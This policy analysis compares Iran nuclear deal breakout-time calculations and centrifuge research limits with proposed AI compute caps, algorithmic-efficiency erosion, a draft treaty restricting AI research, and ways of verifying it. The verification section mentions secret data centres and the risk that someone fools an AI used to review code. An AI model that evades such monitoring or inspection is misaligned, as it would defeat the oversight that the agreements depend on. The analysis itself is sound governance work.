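The parties never settled whether the limits could be restored. In July 2022 the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, proposed a compromise text, and negotiators returned to Vienna in August to discuss it, as Dawn's *Iran nuclear talks restart in Vienna* reported. That same week, Iran had just installed three new IR-6 cascades at Natanz and reportedly told the IAEA that it would add six more cascades of IR-2ms, according to The Media Line's *Iran Operating More Advanced Centrifuges as Nuclear Negotiations Restart*. By May 2023 the effort had failed. Crisis Group's *The Path to a New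 Iran Deal* (2023) blamed both Biden's early hesitation and Iranian obstinacy.

### How much of the loss came from machines

Neither the US officials nor Einhorn nor Levite estimated how much of the lost breakout time was due to experience and how much to centrifuges Iran had already built. Levite listed knowledge, experience, factories, equipment and facilities together as reasons why breakout time under a restored deal would be well short of a year.

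In February 2022, Misztal and Ruhe published a calculation that helps separate some of these causes. They assumed that Iran would run 5,060 IR-1s, keep its other centrifuges in storage and then reinstall all of them in a breakout. One version used the centrifuges Iran had at the time, including about 1,850 advanced ones. The other added those Iran planned to install.

| Step | Existing centrifuges (weeks) | Existing and planned centrifuges (weeks) |
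|---|---|---|
| Take machines out of storage and reinstall them | 3 | 3 |
| Produce about 590 kg of 3.67 percent uranium | 15 | 10 |
| Rearrange the cascades | 2 | 2 |
| Produce about 140 kg of 20 percent uranium | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Produce about 28 kg of 90 percent uranium | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | 26.2 | 19.2 |

They gave these totals as 6.5 and 4.8 months, which implies months of four weeks. In calendar months they are 6.0 and 4.4.

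Their report described Iran's new know-how as "invaluable" and "irreversible" but did not assign any weeks to it. In their calculation, nearly all of the loss comes from existing machines. The advanced centrifuges provided 56 percent of total capacity. If Iran had shipped them abroad or destroyed them, the enrichment steps would have taken about 2.3 times as long. The same calculation then gives a total of about 53 weeks, which would have restored the full year, provided that Iran could not build replacements in the meantime.

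Misztal and Ruhe also overstated the loss by comparing their result with the original twelve months, a figure that left out the IR-2ms Iran already had in storage. If both estimates count stored machines, the time falls from the Institute for Science and International Security's seven months to about six. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a restored deal in early 2022 would have been only slightly weaker than the original.

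### The 2026 calculation

The outlook was much worse after Iran had added thousands more centrifuges. Sharp's *Coming Up Short* (2026) calculates what the old limits would achieve now, using a model that Sharp calls a cartoon. One bomb requires 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium. Making that directly from 3.67 percent uranium takes about 1,000 kilograms of it and 1,000 separative work units (SWU). Each kilogram of 3.67 percent uranium takes 4.7 SWU to produce from natural uranium.

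Under the 2015 limits, Iran would have started a breakout with 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and centrifuges running at 5,000 SWU a year. Sharp assumes that it would have added two cascades of 170 IR-1 centrifuges every month. It would have had the 1,000 kilograms by the end of the seventh month and enough material for a bomb after nine. Rearranging the cascades would have taken more time, bringing the total closer to a year.

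For 2026, Sharp changes two assumptions to match what inspectors saw in 2025. Iran adds six cascades a month instead of two, and each machine has a capacity of about 6 SWU a year. Breakout would then take four to five months under the same limits. Even if Iran had to start with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months. Sharp and Nate Swanson, writing in Foreign Affairs, concluded that what Iran had learned about making and running centrifuges "cannot be bombed away".

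The table gives the time needed to collect the 1,000 kilograms under different combinations of these assumptions. The final enrichment would take up to two more months.

| Starting point | Cascades added per month | SWU per machine | Months to collect 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 limits | 2 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 2015 limits | 6 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 2015 limits | 2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 2015 limits | 6 | 6 | 3.3 |
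| No centrifuges or enriched uranium | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| No centrifuges or enriched uranium | 2 | 6 | 7.9 |

Better machines shorten the time more than faster installation does. But the last row gives a total of about nine months, the same as Sharp's figure for 2015, which excludes time for rearranging cascades. If Iran could add only two cascades a month, a deal that removed all its centrifuges and enriched uranium would work about as well as the original, even though Iran's engineers would still have their knowledge.

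Six cascades a month is about 12,000 machines a year. Iran averaged about 3,500 a year between November 2021 and May 2025, or slightly less than two cascades a month. Sharp acknowledges that Iran may have been drawing on a stockpile in 2025 and that attacks have since damaged its factories. The assumption of 6 SWU is also high for a whole fleet, since the advanced machines that inspectors counted in May 2025 averaged about 3.9 SWU by the Institute's 2021 estimates. With that figure, the case that starts from nothing and adds six cascades a month takes about a month longer.

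Sharp replies that negotiators would need near-perfect information about Iran's stocks and factories before they could rely on a slower rate. They lack it because the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021. That loss may be a bigger obstacle to restoring a long breakout time than the engineers' knowledge. Inspectors could verify the destruction of spare machines and monitor the factories only if they could find them all.

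### What storage could still achieve

Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, wanted Iran to send its centrifuges, components and production equipment to a third country until 2031. Including the production equipment was important because Iran could otherwise use it to replace the centrifuges. He also wanted Iran to disable or convert its advanced enrichment plants. Levite estimated that Iran's actual breakout time in early 2021 was about three months, which he thought left diplomacy little chance of stopping an attempt.

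Supporters of a restored deal compared it with having no deal. The Arms Control Association put Iran's breakout time at about three weeks in early 2022, and its *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal* put it at less than ten days that June. Even with the advanced machines under seal in Iran, the six-month breakout time that Misztal and Ruhe calculated would have been a large improvement. They also wrote that detection and response could become difficult if breakout time fell below two months, so their estimate left a wide margin.

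However, storage accounts for little of that gain. In their calculation, retrieving and reinstalling the centrifuges takes only three of the 26 weeks. Most of the remaining time is needed to make low-enriched uranium that Iran would no longer have in stock. Sealed storage mainly gives early warning, because inspectors would notice if Iran removed the machines. The case for restoring the deal in 2022 was therefore strong, but it depended much more on removing the uranium than on restoring the research limits.

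The gain would also have been temporary, because the R&D plan let Iran expand from January 2026. Misztal and Ruhe expected breakout time to fall to three months or less by 2030.

### Proposals for stricter limits

Proposals since 2025 differ on whether a new deal should focus on what inspectors can check soon or try to stop centrifuge development. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* recommended measures that Iran could carry out quickly to increase transparency and reverse its most sensitive activities. In February 2026, Defense Priorities' *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues* argued that Iran's weakness gave Washington a chance to negotiate a much more restrictive deal than the 2015 one, provided that Washington kept other disputes out of the talks.

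Palti (2026), in *A "Good Deal" with Iran?*, published by the Washington Institute, proposed the strictest limits on research. Palti, a former head of the Mossad's intelligence directorate, wanted limits lasting at least fifty years. Iran would not be allowed to make, run or store advanced centrifuges, including its existing IR-2, IR-4, IR-6 and IR-8 models, and would have to dismantle the factories that make their parts. A separate ban on enrichment research would cover experimental cascades, pilot plants and simulations, and would apply to universities and research institutes. Palti considered these terms sufficient but conceded that Iran would be unlikely to accept them.

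At declared sites, a complete ban on pilot cascades would be simpler to enforce than the old rules. Inspectors would no longer have to decide whether 13 machines are "roughly 10" or how many spares Iran needs, because a single advanced centrifuge would be a violation. Secret sites are the harder problem. The *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) from JINSA, which also published Misztal and Ruhe's estimate, calls for a much fuller inventory of Iran's programme and criticises US policy since 2015 for concentrating on known enrichment sites. JINSA's *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal* also faults the 2015 deal for failing to set a baseline for Iran's centrifuge infrastructure. That criticism is only partly fair, since inspectors had an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows until Iran ended the extra monitoring.

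### Whether inspectors could verify a ban on simulation

The 2015 deal allowed simulation. To verify Palti's proposed ban on it, inspectors would have to detect work that needs no uranium, centrifuges or special building. The simulation code that Salehi described in 2019 would fit on a memory stick. Much of the underlying mathematics, on how gases flow and how fast-spinning parts vibrate, is also used in ordinary engineering, so an inspector who found such a program at a university would have to work out what its users had been modelling.

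Palti suggests that inspectors monitor academic institutions and individual scientists, interview nuclear staff, visit sites without notice and watch some sites remotely in real time. But Palti leaves the details of monitoring the institutions and scientists to the negotiators, and whether the ban could work depends on those details. Continuous monitoring of known computers would make it harder to use them for forbidden work, but engineers could use others. Interviews might expose a large project, but probably not a small group told to keep quiet.

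The 2015 deal sets a discouraging precedent for verifying a ban on centrifuge simulation. Section T of its nuclear annex banned work useful for designing a nuclear weapon, including computer models of nuclear explosives. That should have been easier to verify, since a model of a nuclear explosive has far fewer innocent explanations, but Levite wrote in 2021 that the section had "never been implemented". Levite believed monitoring was possible, but said it would require inspections at suspected sites and Iran's full cooperation in resolving doubts about work with both civilian and military uses.

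Levite's account of Iran's nuclear archive shows how long forbidden nuclear research can stay hidden. The archive held records of weapons work up to 2003, and Iran kept it in Tehran until Israeli agents stole it in 2018. Intelligence services can sometimes expose such research, but an agreement can't depend on them to find it in time.

A ban on simulation could still have some effect, because it would stop open teaching and publication on centrifuge design, and leaked files would be evidence of a breach. But inspectors could not confirm that Iran was complying, and a student's thesis could cause an international dispute. A ban on prototypes and cascades would be more useful, because Iran would still have to build and test a new design before it could rely on it.

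### Where the talks stand

The initial deal of June 2026, a memorandum of understanding, gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear agreement. Earlier that month, US officials described four nuclear issues under discussion, according to a New York Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*: a halt to enrichment, probably for 15 years; the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium; the dismantling of nuclear facilities; and wider inspections. Centrifuge research was not on the list. A halt to enrichment would presumably stop tests with uranium, but Iran could argue that mechanical testing and the production of centrifuge parts were still allowed unless the text explicitly banned them.

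The memorandum only preserved the nuclear "status quo" while the talks continued. Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, called this phrasing odd and would have preferred a commitment by Iran not to repair or advance its programme. Outsiders cannot tell what the clause allows without knowing what Iran was doing when it signed. Dolzikova lists research on advanced centrifuges among the questions a final agreement would still have to settle. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* points out that the memorandum also lets Iran dilute its uranium on site, so it could keep a large stock at a lower enrichment level such as 5 percent. Iran would then start a breakout well ahead of where Sharp's calculations begin.

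The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) warned against judging a new deal by the terms of the 2015 agreement, because Iran's programme had changed too much. It proposed judging the deal instead by whether its limits would significantly lengthen the time Iran needs to build a bomb, and whether inspectors would detect violations quickly enough for other countries to respond.

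The 60 days ended on 17 August without an agreement. On 5 December 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that talks could resume if Washington was serious and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for them, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said that the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and vowed to break the American naval blockade.

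## How better chips and algorithms erode a compute cap

Several proposals for slowing artificial intelligence would cap computing power, usually called compute. Such a cap would be like a limit of 5,060 centrifuges of any model, because engineers could keep raising what each unit achieves. In AI, the gains come from both better chips and better algorithms, and a carefully worded cap can offset only the gains from chips.

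### What a cap counts

Developers train an AI model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting it as they go. They measure the work in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored.

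Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute takes both the operations and the methods into account:

effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is 1 in the starting year. If new methods later need a third as many operations for the same result, efficiency is 3, and a run of 10²⁴ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁴.

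A government could cap a developer's hardware spending, the number of chips it uses, or the number of operations it runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so a fixed budget buys about 1.7 times as much after two years. A cap on the number of chips can erode faster, since five of Nvidia's H100 chips match sixteen of its older A100s by Barnett's figures. A developer who replaced every A100 with an H100 would have about three times the capacity under the same cap.

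Faster chips reach a cap on operations sooner but do not loosen it. However, they make the cap easier to break in secret, because a smaller hidden site can do the work. Better algorithms loosen all three kinds of cap. The table assumes a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms.

| What the cap counts | Gain from better chips over two years | Gain from better algorithms over two years | Effective compute under the same cap |
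|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on hardware | 1.7 times | 36 times | about 61 times |
| Number of chips | about 3.2 times, if H100s replace A100s | 36 times | about 115 times |
| Operations | None | 36 times | 36 times |

Uranium enrichment has no real counterpart to this algorithmic gain. A better centrifuge does more separative work, but the separative work needed for a bomb stays the same for a given starting material and level of waste. A cap on separative work units (SWU) would therefore have remained equally strict as centrifuges improved, whereas a cap on operations gets a little weaker every month because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations.

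### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to separate new models from each other. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then modelled each model's capability *C* as

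*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with *F* smaller by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

Estimating *k* required models that differed in compute but not in method. There was enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

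At that rate, a cap fixed today would permit 36 times the effective compute after two years. Regulators would have to divide the cap by six every year to keep capability constant. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of *k*. The two older LLaMA families imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical error, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

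Published estimates of the rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). How long a cap lasts depends heavily on which rate is used.

| Yearly gain | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Time until the same capability takes a hundredth of the operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 81 times | 2.1 years |
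| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

The last column also gives the time until an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match a run of 10²⁴ today. *The Closing Window* identifies both this problem and the falling cap. As the required compute shrinks, small clusters that nobody monitors become sufficient. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

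The highest estimate is probably too high. Two objections in the comments on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong forum post, are that developers tune newer models more heavily to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also complicate the estimate because they use more compute after training, which a count of training operations leaves out.

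Researchers also disagree about how much algorithms matter at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that gains in the most capable models have come mainly from training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, and that algorithms contributed only modestly. By contrast, Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms provide a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain in capability, about 0.3 of 0.55 units. Reasoning models may explain part of the gap, since the "Secret Sauce" study excluded them and Ho and colleagues consider them a notable algorithmic advance.

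The disagreement matters more for how much a cap would slow the leading developers than for how quickly the cap erodes. Erosion depends on how much compute someone later needs to reach an existing capability. The "Secret Sauce" study also finds that algorithms have their largest effects there, below the frontier.

### Evidence from late 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource.

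A cap of 10²⁶ operations per run would therefore have allowed most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the training stage that follows initial training on text. Another user replied that the claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more. That is a fair correction, but it barely strengthens the case for a cap at that level, since models trained with less compute tend to catch up.

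A month earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

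The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

METR measured capability, not the number of operations needed to reach it, but a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a sixfold yearly improvement would become 36-fold, and a cap would erode as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. No one has published a measurement that confirms this or rules it out.

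One response is to cap something closer to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers base shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Perplexity would automatically reflect better first-stage algorithms, much as the measured output of each IR-2m would have determined how many Iran could install. But Kaplan points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from models that anyone can download. At constant perplexity, their capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace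 of improvement.

### Whether small experiments are enough

A limit on AI experiments would slow algorithmic progress only if that progress depended on large experiments, as Iran's centrifuge development depended on testing in large cascades.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this against the historical record by listing 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, finding the paper that introduced each one, and estimating the operations and hardware its experiments used. The experiments often used very little compute. Those for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would use 25,000 times as many.

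Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100s, which cost roughly $250,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A cap on total operations and a cap on hardware would block different innovations. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and researchers did not have to train a model to know the answer would be identical. But some of the nine needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s, so a cap on hardware could have stopped it even though a cap on total operations would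 not have.

The study counts only the experiments in published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that ideas work in large models. Counting those would make a cap look more effective. But researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, which would make a cap less effective. The sample also covers only the first stage of training and only models whose developers published their methods. Barnett did not estimate how much each innovation contributed, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

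Innovations may be requiring more compute over time. Among those that needed a measurable number of operations, the number grew about 2.5 times a year, and the hardware requirement across the sample grew 2.1 times a year. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation would need 10²⁴ operations and about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

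### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher limited to the small run might reasonably discard it. For methods like this, a cap on experiments would work much as the cascade limits did, by preventing researchers from seeing effects that appear only at full scale.

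*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) combines experiments with extrapolation and finds that two scale-dependent changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Over the same period, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. The study therefore suggests that steady algorithmic progress may owe more to growing compute than to a steady supply of new ideas.

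If so, a binding cap would slow its own erosion, because methods would stop gaining value from larger runs. It also means the sixfold estimate may be wrong for the small runs a strict cap would allow. Ho and colleagues assumed that compute requirements fall at the same rate at every scale. They acknowledged that the requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but lacked the data to check.

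Davidson doubts that the effect is large in practice and illustrates why with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, and Davidson guesses that companies measure more often than once a year.

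The two arguments concern different spans of time. Over six years of rapid growth in compute, scale effects can add up to most of the total, but they may be small between one model and the next. A cap would probably keep eroding at first, then more slowly as developers used up the methods that already work at the permitted size. The timing of that slowdown is unknown.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

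AI systems can now supply much more research labour, so it matters whether extra labour can make up for fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With these exponents, a tenfold cut in research compute would reduce progress to about 35 percent of its previous pace. To restore the pace, a company would need 6.6 times as much labour.

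Tadepalli used the formula to reinterpret METR's result. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for testing the extra ideas. Some of the speed-up that METR credited to AI would then be due to that compute, and Tadepalli puts AI's own share below 50 percent. This is a reason for rules that restrict compute for research as well as for large training runs.

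The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli maintains that the main conclusion does not depend on the exact equation. The form of the equation matters for a cap, because it lets more labour make up for any shortage of compute. Tadepalli also writes that researchers without compute "can't find out which of their ideas work", which suggests a harder limit. If that is closer to the truth, thousands of extra AI systems doing research would spend most of their time waiting for chips. These systems also need chips to run, so a cap on all the chips a company owns would restrict both their labour and their experiments, while a cap on single training runs would restrict neither.

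It is hard to tell from the historical record how much a compute cap would slow AI progress, because compute and capability have grown together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. In this model, slower compute growth slows capability growth. *metr time horizons now 10x year* counters that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without compute growing faster than before, which suggests that companies can find methods that need less compute, such as reinforcement learning. The post also offers a guess that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest otherwise for 2026.

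Barnett and Tadepalli seem to disagree about research limits because they measured different things. Barnett counted the compute behind single successful ideas, while Tadepalli's formula covers all the compute used for research, including failures. Many good ideas may each take little compute to test, even though finding them takes thousands of tests. Barnett mentions the example of a monthly allowance of 10²¹ operations, which would have let a group repeat all the transformer paper's experiments 25 times a month. That allowance would barely restrict a small group with one good idea, but it would severely restrict a company that relies on testing everything.

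### When compute keeps growing during a pause

Even if both sides stopped improving their models, growing stocks of chips would make an agreement more fragile. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. He asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed research. The leader would have that long to notice and respond, so the period is similar to breakout time in the Iran deal.

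At the start of the pause, the answer is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. In the model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from techniques that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower must then rely on its own slower research.

Both countries keep adding chips while they comply, and the model assumes their compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A programme that starts later in the pause therefore takes less time to reach the same result, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

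| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed to deter cheating (expected detections per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

An inspection system that detects cheating within ten months would be adequate on the first day. After a year it would be too slow.

Gan also calculates when the agreement stops being worthwhile. Each country compares what it would gain by cheating with the risk that the other catches it in time and restarts the race. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, but neither country will accept monitoring whose burden exceeds its gain from the agreement. With the values Gan chose, the most monitoring they would accept yields 0.056 expected detections a month, which is enough only while catching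 up takes at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower can catch up faster than that.

The minimum level of monitoring provides weak security. A cheater would not gain on average, but inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time.

How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the inputs. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last until month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting research has the same effect. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the basic monitoring cost.

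The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so none of these figures is a forecast. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. But in Gan's example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to gain a military advantage.

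The shrinking response time depends less on these choices. In the model, it results from growing compute, so capping each country's total computing capacity would stop it, but capping single training runs would not. However, Gan's model also assumes that algorithms don't improve while both sides comply. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, less than the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms. If better algorithms increased effective research compute by as much, two countries that froze their chips but kept publishing new methods would lose response time faster than in Gan's example.

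## Proposed limits on AI research compared with the centrifuge rules

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, which weakens every kind of compute cap, so some proposals would also restrict the research that produces them. The most detailed is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The institute's leaders argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. The draft therefore accepts sacrifices that most governments would refuse today, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

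### The draft agreement of November 2025

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries could join. Article IV would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Developers would need permission for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would have to show inspectors all the training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

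Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the computing power it needs
- methods for training outside monitored sites or getting round the limits on operations
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Governments would have to stop people from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

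Without Article VIII's research ban, developers could get more and more out of each permitted training run. Article IV's approved list in turn helps inspectors enforce the ban, because an unfamiliar technique in a training run is evidence that someone has done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

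A new technical body would decide what to ban. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as "controlled", which governments monitor, or "prohibited". The division could also propose new boundaries. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, its director-general could change the rules alone for up to thirty days.

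Either country could therefore block a new research ban that hurt its own companies. For large training runs, the approved list reduces this risk because a new technique is prohibited until the technical body adds it. The Iran deal's list of permitted centrifuges worked the same way. Small experiments have no such list, so inspectors would have to judge whether the work might "significantly increase model capabilities", a far vaguer standard than "roughly 10" machines.

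### Verifying a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's first-named author, describes 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that inspectors could use to check compliance.

| Target | Mechanisms | Most promising, in Scher's view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | AI research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
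| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Automated review of all their code | Inspectors must be sure that the review misses nothing and that nobody can fool the reviewing AI |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, and monitoring what people use existing models for | Covers only chips that inspectors know about |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities |

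Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly, while much of the chip monitoring needs more development first. Scher expects little from some of the cheaper measures. Signed statements from employees that no banned research is under way would not stop a competent cheat. Registering research plans in advance would mainly prevent accidental violations, and it is hard to predict where research will lead. Tests that find an unexplained gain in a model's capabilities could justify an investigation but not prove a breach. These are Scher's informal judgements of costs and benefits, and Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban overall.

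Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. Once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any human experts, so interviews and whistleblowers will be less useful.

The 2025 draft let inspectors concentrate on training because it assumed that existing models could do little to advance AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest otherwise, which has already weakened the draft. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of a new model.

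### Duration and exit

The draft would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the limits after researchers had spent years solving safety problems, among other conditions. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or disable them permanently.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a much shorter commitment of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction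 of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

The Iran deal is a good test of fixed expiry dates, though Finke does not discuss it. Finke rates such dates highly for precedent and ease of verification but poorly for accuracy, since the danger may not have passed by the chosen date. Developers might also use the waiting period to prepare for the expiry. Iran did something similar in 2018, when it announced a rotor factory far larger than it needed for the production the deal allowed.

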